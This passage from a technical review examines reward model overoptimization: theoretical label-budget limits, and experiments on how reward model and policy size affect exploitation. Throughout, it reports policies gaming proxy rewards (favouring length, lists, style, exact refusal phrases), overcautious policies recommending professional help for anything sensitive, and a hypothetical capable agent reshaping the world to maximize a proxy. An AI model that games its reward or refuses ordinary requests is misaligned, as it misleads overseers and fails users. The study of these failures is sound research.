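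Real comparisons reveal only which answer is better, which is less than this argument assumes. Yet a developer can get fairly close to the limit by concentrating the comparisons on few answers. With 300,000 comparisons, judges could compare every pair among 774 answers and rank them all, and the policy would choose the highest-ranked admissible one. In general, M comparisons can rank about √(2M) answers this way. The logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so for a fixed p and very large M and K, the achievable gain is at least 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper limit. Random label errors don't change the form of this result, because if each answer takes part in hundreds of comparisons, the share it wins is a good guide to its rank.

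The theorem suggests that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). With p at 0.01, for instance, the two limits are equal at 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and at 8.7 nats for 300,000 comparisons, or about 34 and 16,000 draws under best-of-n.

### What the labels reveal about other answers

The theorem's upper limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, so no reward model could exceed it, whatever its size. Size could still matter, because the theorem rules out by assumption the main way it could help. The theorem treats the qualities of different answers as independent, so learning that one clear, accurate answer beat a vague one reveals nothing about the next clear, accurate answer, whereas reward models are useful because they can apply what they learn from one comparison to other answers.

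Labels help with a new prompt only through the overlap p, which makes the same answers admissible again. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. Taken literally, p would be almost zero for answers of a paragraph or more, because two prompts almost never share a suitable answer word for word. The theorem would then allow almost no gain on new prompts.

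The theorem can be applied to model size if p is read more loosely, as how much a reward model can carry over from labelled answers to new ones, and if larger base models carry over more. Because p and M appear only as a product, doubling p would then have the same effect as doubling the number of comparisons, at any M. This matches the claim that larger base models need fewer labels, but the theorem does not specify how p would change with model size.

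*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes nearly the opposite. In its model, an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of d features taken from a pretrained language model without its output layer, and only the weights are unknown. Every comparison therefore helps determine the score of every answer, including unlabelled ones. The error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/M), where M is the number of comparisons. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this factor is 0.72 for 8,000 comparisons and 0.12 for 300,000.

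This theory doesn't predict a benefit from size either. Larger models usually have more features (a larger d), so they need more labels. Size might still help if larger models have better features, but Zhu and colleagues assume that the features describe quality perfectly from the start, which leaves out differences in how well models generalize. Aouad and colleagues leave out generalization between answers.

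Even with perfect features, a small average error doesn't make optimization safe. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which always picking the highest-scoring answer falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible quality on average, for any number of comparisons above one. The error in the weights is small only for differences that appear in the labelled pairs. If the answers in each pair were nearly always equally formal, the weight on formality could be badly wrong, and a policy could exploit that error by writing very formal answers. Zhu and colleagues address this by lowering the scores of answers unlike those in the data. With some assumptions about which answers the data cover, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to √(d/M).

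A count of comparisons also doesn't capture how informative each one is. The theorem requires judges to compare pairs chosen without knowledge of quality. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs of answers, one the best of several and the other random, using a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a linear head. When the better answer was the best of 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs in which it was the best of two. A Skywork reward model judged the answers. A human judge would have to read about 33,000 answers for the smaller set and about 16,000 for the larger one, so using fewer pairs may not reduce human effort.

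### A plateau or a fall

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the theorem's upper limit on quality stays flat, so the theorem also gives no reason to expect quality to fall. In the construction that comes close to this limit, the reward model's score is the expected quality given the labels. The average score therefore always equals the average quality, and a larger K never makes the best policy worse. Aouad and colleagues warn that exceeding the budget risks overoptimization, but the evidence for this comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, not from the theorem.

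The reason is that unlabelled answers are harmless in this model. Their average quality is μ, the same as the initial policy's, so a policy that optimizes a meaningless score among them ends up with the same average quality it started with. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model without this property. Most outcomes in that model are worth close to nothing, but a policy that knows nothing does much better than that because it lacks the skill to change much. In one of the paper's examples, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies still, while a superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce images that score highly.

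Marklund and colleagues measure the information a designer supplies in bits. A reward model can't contain more information about the true reward than its training data, and each comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons supply at most 300,000 bits. They proved that, under their conditions, a proxy safe enough for a sufficiently capable agent would require an impractically large number of bits. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Whether the true reward plateaus or falls therefore depends on what the unlabelled episodes are like, and can't be determined from the number of labels alone.

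### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain grows with M, using their 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The researchers paired the answers without regard to quality, which made 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000.

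For the evaluation they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. They tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192, or 8.0 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n. Then they fitted curves of the form

gain = a + b · f(M)

to ten values of M, with four choices of the function f. R² is the share of the variation in the gain that a curve accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
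|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels and best-of-n, the R² for √log M was 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. The noisy labels came from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and about a third of them differed from the exact ones.

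The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely separate √log M from log M, especially for the smallest proxy, where the difference was not statistically significant and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly better. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √log M plotted against log M is almost a straight line, departing from it at the midpoint by only 4% of the total rise. With exact labels, tests still favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. The difference matters for extrapolation, because going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add 59% of the rise already measured under √log M and 74% under log M.

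The square root comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution, but the gold scores were not quite normal. They were skewed towards low values on four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined. The formula may therefore fit because many slowly rising curves look alike over this range, rather than because the simplified model is correct.

The researchers used best-of-n and reweighting instead of training a policy. Reweighting raises the probability of high-scoring answers among the same 8,192 answers. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach, but it can't produce answers the initial policy would almost never write. The researchers found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

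### What the intercept changes

Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.53 to 3.55. If the gain were proportional to √log M, it would grow by 40%. But the fitted curve is a + b√log M, so the growth also depends on the intercept a. If a were −2b, the gain would rise from 0.53b to 1.55b, almost threefold. R² would be the same in both cases. The close fits therefore support the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain that the theorem allows.

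Low overlap would produce this kind of negative intercept. The next table gives the theorem's limit from the comparisons, not including the limit from K.

| Overlap p | Limit with 600 comparisons | Limit with 300,000 comparisons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77σ | 5.16σ | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.26σ | 4.17σ | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 1.26σ | 3.58σ | 2.8 |

When what a reward model learns from one prompt applies little to others, the first few hundred comparisons help little and later ones help relatively more. A fitted intercept accounts for this effect but doesn't identify its cause.

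Part of the rise at the low end could also come from additional updates instead of additional information, because each proxy made a single pass through its data and each update used 600 comparisons. The proxy with 600 comparisons had one update, and the one with 300,000 had 500. The repetition test by Gao and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation, but even its smallest run had about 31 updates.

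About three of the ten values of M are at or below the 2,000-comparison threshold. If the gain had been flat across those three and then followed the curve perfectly, R² would have been about 0.976. The smallest proxy's R² was 0.992, which makes such a flat stretch unlikely and is a reason to think the threshold was specific to the 2022 setup. The fit at 4 billion parameters is looser and doesn't rule out a flat stretch.

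R² measures how closely the points follow a curve, not how high the curve is, so the lower value for the 4-billion-parameter proxy does not mean that it selected worse answers. The statistical tests compare formulas for the same proxy, not proxies of different sizes. Estimating how many labels a larger proxy saves would require comparing the fitted values of a and b across proxies. If the larger proxy had a higher a and the same b, its advantage in gain would stay constant, but its advantage in labels would grow. For example, if its a were higher by 0.1b, the larger proxy would match a smaller one trained on 1.7 times as many comparisons at 600 comparisons, and 2.1 times as many at 300,000. If it had a higher b, the gap in gain would widen as labels accumulate, as it did above the threshold in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

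## Training policies against reward models of different sizes

Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards answers it would almost never have written before, unlike the selection methods that Aouad and colleagues used. The reward model has had the least chance to learn about these answers. To measure how much its size matters for them, researchers need to train a separate policy against each size of reward model and evaluate each policy with a judge other than the reward model that trained it.

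### Two halves of one dataset

Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained reward models of seven sizes on each half. They then trained a policy against a model from one half and scored the results with models from the other. If a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model it was trained against, a model trained on different comparisons should not reward that quirk.

In every run, the two scores agreed at first, but later the training reward model gave the higher one. In the plotted example, the gap opened after about 150,000 training samples.

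In one version of the experiment, policies of all seven sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Comparing the two versions at one policy size isolates the effect of the reward model. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly when a 52-billion-parameter model evaluated them, which supports the conclusion of Bai and colleagues that larger reward models are more robust.

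They also pointed out that larger reward models separated good policies from bad ones more clearly. This is weaker evidence, because differences in score represent log-odds, so a wider separation may only mean that the larger reward model is more confident. Ranking finished policies is also easier than scoring a policy accurately while it trains to raise that score.

Bai and colleagues called these experiments inconclusive because reward models from the two halves can fail in the same way. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves, so if they liked answers with broken links, both sets of reward models could learn to score those answers highly, and no gap would appear between their scores. The 52-billion-parameter reward model used for scoring probably also shared more errors with a training reward model of its own size than with a small one. Small policies were also at a disadvantage because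 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the labelled answers. Some small runs became unstable and ended early.

Human judgements confirmed that even a large reward model can overestimate a policy's improvement. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of a later policy and found that it had improved much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the difference arose because the policy was trained to add one answer to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the models being compared wrote every answer.

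Earlier in the project, many policies also showed plain overoptimization, recommending therapy or professional help in response to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. In a run with a 52-billion-parameter policy and reward model, harmlessness scores had risen into the upper tail of the scores for the labelled data, while helpfulness scores were still in the usual range.

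### A policy that is its own reward model

Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, rely on a fact about the penalized reward that reinforcement learning maximizes. The best policy under that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β), where π₀ is its initial probability. Solving for r gives

r = β log(π/π₀) + c,

where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. The policy therefore implies a reward for every answer. The usual comparison loss depends only on score differences, so c cancels, and the loss becomes

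loss = log(1 + exp(β log(π_bad/π₀_bad) − β log(π_good/π₀_good))).

This is direct preference optimization (DPO). When β is 0.1, raising the preferred answer's implied reward by 1 relative to the other answer's multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward corresponds to an even larger change in the policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. It used DPO and two related losses at seven values of β, which controls how strongly a model is held to its starting point. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point, got worse almost immediately, and won far fewer comparisons. The largest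 was less prone to overoptimization, and it showed little or no decline with the IPO loss, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers rather than an ever wider one. When β allowed large changes, 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of the data.

The smallest model's implied reward also tracked answer length much more closely. The researchers suggested that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features. This would explain how a larger reward model could be more robust after training on the same comparisons, although the experiment doesn't show that length caused the decline.

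These results provide only indirect evidence about reward model size because the policy and the reward model are the same network, so going from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters improves both. The experiment is also weak evidence for the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, because a quadratic in d, essentially their formula for best-of-n, fits these win rates about equally well.

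Overoptimization can occur here without a separate reward model because the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and judges split evenly between A and B but never see C. A policy that writes A and B half the time each has the lowest possible loss. A policy that almost always writes C has the same loss, even if C is terrible, as long as it has lowered the probabilities of A and B by the same factor.

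### Reward models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Raychev and colleagues again separated the reward model from the policy, so they could change its size without changing the policy. They kept the DPO loss, but the reward model supplied the labels during training. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the reward model compared them in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, they dropped the pair. Otherwise the policy trained on the preferred story, then wrote new ones.

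The original labels came from readers' votes on stories posted to Reddit. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters was trained on 21,000 pairs of these stories to serve as the gold reward model. Its preferences matched 79% of the vote-derived labels on 1,000 held-out pairs. It then relabelled about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

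Each size of reward model came in two versions. The answer-only version learned to output its verdict directly by imitating the gold labels. The reasoning version wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

The gold model compared stories from snapshots saved every ten steps, and Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The table gives the average rating of each run's five best snapshots for a policy with 4 billion parameters. The reasoning figure at 4 billion is calculated from the gap they reported between the two versions.

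| Reward model size | Answer-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 8 billion | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14 billion | 1630 | 1437 |

Increasing the size of an answer-only reward model improved the policy trained against it, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. The 163-point difference between the policies trained against the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models means that the gold model would choose the latter policy's stories about 72% of the time. Reasoning reward models improved greatly between 4 and 8 billion parameters but not beyond.

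Across the answer-only runs, Raychev and colleagues fitted a gain of 136 points per doubling of the reward model and 176 per doubling of the policy. From 4 to 14 billion parameters, the measured gain was only about 90 points per doubling, so larger gains among the smallest models probably raise the average. The fit covers both versions and uses six coefficients for 16 runs. Raychev and colleagues offered it as a summary rather than a prediction.

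Whether it was better to enlarge the policy or the reward model also depended on the type of reward model. With answer-only reward models, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter reward model reached 1645, while a 4-billion-parameter policy with an 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 1513. With reasoning reward models, the first pairing reached 1402 and the second reached 1488.

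The problem of a proxy that copies its gold model affects this experiment too. The gold model was only 2.3 times as large as the biggest proxy, came from the same family, and generated all the proxies' labels. Some of the benefit of size may therefore come from matching the gold model's particular preferences. The gold model also gave high ratings to stories with little variety. In the run where the policy and the answer-only reward model both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot began with the same line. A person reading several of them would notice the repetition, but the gold model was given only two stories at a time.

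### When the more accurate reward model trains the worse policy

At every size, the reasoning version agreed with the gold labels on human-written stories more often than the answer-only version did. Yet the answer-only version trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, whether Raychev and colleagues compared peak ratings or the averages of the five best snapshots. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Peak ratings averaged 126 points higher with the answer-only version, though in three of the eight settings the gap was within the estimated error.

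The same thing happened within a single training run of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

In one run, a policy's rating from its own reasoning reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These gold ratings come from a different set of matches and aren't comparable with those in the table.) By the end, a policy trained with an untuned reasoning model had overtaken it with a gold rating of 542, even though reasoning models of that size agreed with only about 60% of the gold labels before tuning. The first policy was still ahead ten steps earlier, so this lead is weaker evidence of overoptimization than the 300-point fall.

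Two reward models with the same accuracy can affect a policy differently because they misrank different pairs. Misranking a pair reverses the policy's update on it, and some pairs change the policy much more than others. The trainer also discards different pairs depending on the reward model. Raychev and colleagues derived this from the DPO loss but did not have the data to test whether it explained their results.

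They also could not attribute the reversal to reasoning itself, because the two versions were trained in different ways. The gold model may also have favoured the answer-only reward models, since it was an answer-only Qwen3 model too. Perhaps fine-tuned models revert to their original preferences on unfamiliar text. In that case, the answer-only reward models would share the gold model's preferences on the policy's new stories, and the gold model would score policies trained with them too highly.

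As a check, a much larger Qwen3 model made 80 comparisons between stories from the two versions' best snapshots. It preferred the answer-only story 42 times, in 17 of 40 comparisons for the 4-billion-parameter reward models and 25 of 40 for the 14-billion-parameter ones. Raychev and colleagues called this inconclusive, which is true of the question of which version is better. But the gold ratings imply that the answer-only version would win about 69% and 82% of these comparisons, or 60 of the 80. That is 75%, well above the 63% at the top of the 95% interval for Qwen3's preference. Qwen3 therefore seems not to share the gold model's strong preference for the answer-only version. Qwen3 was not used to compare policies trained with reward models of different sizes, so the size results depend on the gold model alone.

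### What accuracy leaves out

Razin and colleagues proved that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if it scores the policy's likely answers almost equally. Suppose three answers are equally likely. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first pushes the policy towards the best answer 50 times as strongly.

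They measured this spread by the variance of the scores, and proved that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. An eightfold drop in variance doubles that minimum. They first put all their reward models on a common scale, because multiplying all the scores by a constant above 1 would increase the variance. Even on a common scale, a reward model can give widely varying scores to answers that the policy almost never writes and nearly equal scores to those it does write.

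To test the theory, they trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on comparisons labelled by a gold model. The mix of answers varied, with some pairs coming from the policy itself and others from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They also compressed the gold scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores had little spread. The table shows three of the five models and both versions of the gold scores.

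| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, even the ordinary gold scores did worse than one of the learned reward models. Learned reward models stopped helping sooner, though, and could harm the policy with further training, so accuracy mattered more in long runs.

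Across the five learned reward models and the deliberately compressed one, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28, but this negative value depends partly on the compressed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. In another experiment, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its own score the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best answers.

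The main experiment did not test the effect of size, because all five learned models started from the same network. A larger reward model's scores might vary more, or less, across a policy's answers than a smaller model's, and accuracy tests would not detect the difference. Such a difference could explain why the two POLAR models were about equally accurate on preference tests but produced policies of different quality, though nobody has checked.

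*RewardBench 2* tested how well benchmark scores predict both uses of a reward model. For best-of-n, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but suitable reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that performed nearly the same. The researchers' own Llama 3.1 reward models scored 72.8 with 8 billion parameters and 76.1 with 70 billion. An improvement of that size would probably help with best-of-n, but the plateau suggests it might not help much in reinforcement learning. However, the researchers reported only the best checkpoint for each reward model.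 If a larger reward model mainly delays overoptimization, its advantage would appear late in training, and selecting the best checkpoint would hide much of it.

A reward model's starting point could matter more than its benchmark score. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy, because they started from a version of Llama whose post-training differed from the policy's. The policy also did worse when it and the reward model had been trained on different prompts. Razin and colleagues had also found that different policies did best with different reward models, as their theory predicts. A developer who replaces a matched reward model with a larger one from another family could therefore end up with a worse policy.

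### Changing the size of the policy

Larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning reward model, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, but the largest policy still had the highest peak.

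Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Both findings can hold if a larger policy changes more in each step, but the surviving KL records from the newer study are too incomplete to check this. Bai and colleagues also measured progress by the square root of KL divergence, and their curves for policies trained against the same reward model were roughly parallel.

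Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also varied the size of the policy in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. Fixed rules supplied the rewards, so the results don't show how a reward model's size affects training. One rule scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A better rule also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model then estimated how many answers exploited the reward instead of doing the task.

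| Policy size | Form only | Form and reference keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger policies exploited both rules less often. Enlarging the policy from 2 to 32 billion parameters reduced exploitation more than giving the smallest policy the better rule. But a large policy can have few blatant exploits and still lose quality in training. The judge also compared each answer with one from the same model before reinforcement learning. Under the poorer rule, 54.9% of the largest policy's answers had become worse, compared with 40.0% of the smallest policy's answers under the better rule.

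The benefit of policy size also depended on the training algorithm. In an extreme test, Yao and colleagues heavily rewarded one exact refusal phrase and penalized everything else. As the policy grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitation rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with the DAPO algorithm but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO.

Making the rule more elaborate did not always reduce exploitation. When Yao and colleagues added points for mentioning objects in the image, exploitation rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at every policy size, because a policy could name objects without using them in its reasoning. A similar addition lowered exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5% on questions about charts, where a large vision model, rather than a keyword rule, checked the evidence. They attributed the difference to the reliability of the check, although the two experiments also used different tasks.

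## Tests on answers built to mislead reward models

Training a policy against every size of reward model takes a lot of computing, and the outcome also depends on the policy and the training algorithm. A test that takes less computing only requires the reward model to score pairs of answers. In each pair, the worse answer has a feature that a reward model may wrongly reward, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone. The more often the model scores the worse answer higher, the more it relies on these features.

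These pairs are built to imitate a shift that optimization causes as a side effect, in which a cue such as length stops correlating with quality. Gao and colleagues attributed β, the coefficient for the decline in true quality, mostly to failures of this kind.

### Changing the style but not the content

For *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) usually had GPT-4o write both the correct and the wrong answer, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognizing which answer came from a stronger language model. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

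Every answer came in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with headings, lists and bold text. Easy accuracy covers pairs in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy covers pairs in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers pairs in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Random guessing would score 50% on all three.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
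|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR, 10.7 billion | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models, yet it did worse than chance on hard pairs, where style favoured the wrong answer. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it favoured plain answers. A high hard score can therefore come from a bias towards plain answers. Normal accuracy better measures how well a model judges content, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects its judgement.

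### Errors that no test author listed

A test like this covers only the cues its designers thought of. Liu, Yao and colleagues noticed that one 13-billion-parameter reward model strongly preferred code that came with no explanation, a bias their test was not designed to measure.

An optimized policy can find such biases even if no one has listed them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained policies to be helpful, using five reward models. With three of them, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so a test author studying them would have had no reason to include pairs that test for a bias toward lists.

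Good results on a fixed test may therefore not carry over to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. Style-controlled pairs may be a better guide. In a small experiment by Liu, Yao and colleagues, scores on their test correlated at 0.55 with the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

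### Eight reward models on RewardHackBench

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs. Of these, 784 cover law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers for these pairs. A language model then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from LLMBar, an existing general-purpose test. The flaws fall into five groups: false signs of authority, broken reasoning, excessive deference or caution, answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides errors.

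Eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters ranked the better answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. A model with 8 billion parameters was the most accurate. The largest model scored 79.9%, below the 82.8% scored by a model with 3 billion parameters.

The 20-billion-parameter model did better than the 3-billion one on six of the 13 subcategories, worse on five and equally well on two, and the counts were the same against the 8-billion one. Liu, Bo and colleagues wrote that it trailed both on most subcategories, but their results don't support this. Its average was lower because of the pairs in which the wrong answer responds to a different question. It was right on 66% of those, compared with 82% for the 3-billion model and 92% for the 8-billion one. On all the other pairs, it was slightly ahead at 84.1%, while the 3-billion model scored 83.1% and the 8-billion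 one 81.5%.

Training data probably accounts for much of that weakness. Both of the smaller models came from the Skywork series. *RewardBench 2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on Skywork's preference data picked the on-topic answer 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the same base model trained on another dataset. The eight models on RewardHackBench also differ in model family and release date, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size. Newer data can outweigh a very large difference in size. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model, from 2024, averaged 69.5 on RM-Bench, while a 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2025 averaged 74.4.

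### Comparisons within one family

Comparing models within one series removes most of these differences. The results below come from *RM-Bench*. The two Tulu pairs are the best-controlled comparisons, because the two models in each pair use the same preference data.

| Reward models | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2.5, mixed data | 13 billion | 69.7 | 61.6 | 46.2 |
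| | 70 billion | 72.8 | 65.6 | 50.7 |
| Tulu 2.5, UltraFeedback | 13 billion | 55.2 | 48.1 | 40.1 |
| | 70 billion | 78.3 | 64.8 | 45.4 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| | 20 billion | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 |
| SteerLM | 13 billion | 73.8 | 54.9 | 34.8 |
| | 70 billion | 48.3 | 54.9 | 54.3 |

The larger model had higher hard accuracy in all four pairs of models, but for different reasons. The larger SteerLM model no longer favoured elaborate answers, so it gained 19.5 points on hard pairs and lost 25.5 on easy ones, but it was no better at judging content. With UltraFeedback, the larger model was much better at judging content, but the gap between easy and hard accuracy grew from 15 to 33 points. Averaging exaggerates that growth because the smaller model's biases, towards elaborate answers in chat and plain ones in mathematics, partly cancelled out. Style still strongly affected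 the larger model, which was right on only 24% of hard chat pairs.

The second Skywork series, which used 26 million training pairs for every model, improved more steadily with size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues reported RM-Bench averages of 74.4, 78.7, 81.6 and 82.6 for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These averages include the easy pairs, so they don't show whether the larger models relied less on style. On JudgeBench, which uses pairs of answers to difficult problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.5, below the 1.7-billion-parameter model's 72.9.

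A larger reward model can also be better overall but worse at spotting one kind of flaw. *RewardBench 2* trained reward models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the same data. Each test question has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing would score 25%.

| Starting model and preference data | Parameters | Average of six categories | Factual errors | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
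| Tulu 3, Tulu data | 8 billion | 63.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 |
| | 70 billion | 66.2 | 79.6 | 63.2 |
| Tulu 3, Tulu and Skywork data | 8 billion | 68.2 | 73.3 | 88.9 |
| | 70 billion | 72.2 | 80.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1, Tulu and Skywork data | 8 billion | 72.8 | 74.3 | 90.7 |
| | 70 billion | 76.1 | 81.3 | 86.5 |

The larger models were 5 to 8 points better at rejecting factual errors and 4 to 11 points worse at rejecting off-topic answers. Each row is the best of several runs, and the researchers did most of their tuning at 8 billion parameters, which puts the larger models at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage would also apply to factual errors, where the larger models scored higher every time.

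Larger reward models don't always do worse on off-topic answers. On RewardHackBench, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter version by 15 points on these answers. It also scored 10 points higher overall, or about 3 points per doubling in size. It did worse only on false signs of authority, where its accuracy was 84%, compared with 90% for the smaller model.

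### Missing features or badly weighted ones

A small reward model might fail these tests because its base model never learned to represent the flaw, or because its scalar head gives the wrong weight to features the base model did learn. Liu, Bo and colleagues provided some evidence on this by editing only the head. For each of the reward model's three or four weakest subcategories, they took training pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the differences between the two answers' final vectors. They then removed the part of the head's weights that lay along these average differences.

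Across all the test pairs, this raised the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model from 67.5% to about 80%, about the same as the unedited 20-billion-parameter model. The same edit raised the larger model only to about 83%, so the gap between the two shrank from 12 points to 3. Much of the small model's weakness seems to have been in the weighting, which suggests that a few well-chosen comparisons can sometimes replace a much larger model.

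The edit used only 157 training pairs, but most of them had the same kinds of flaw as the test. The edit can't correct a flaw that nobody has listed. Liu, Bo and colleagues did not optimize a policy against the edited models.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

Eisenstein and colleagues studied unlisted errors by comparing reward models with one another. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch at three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each size had five versions that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

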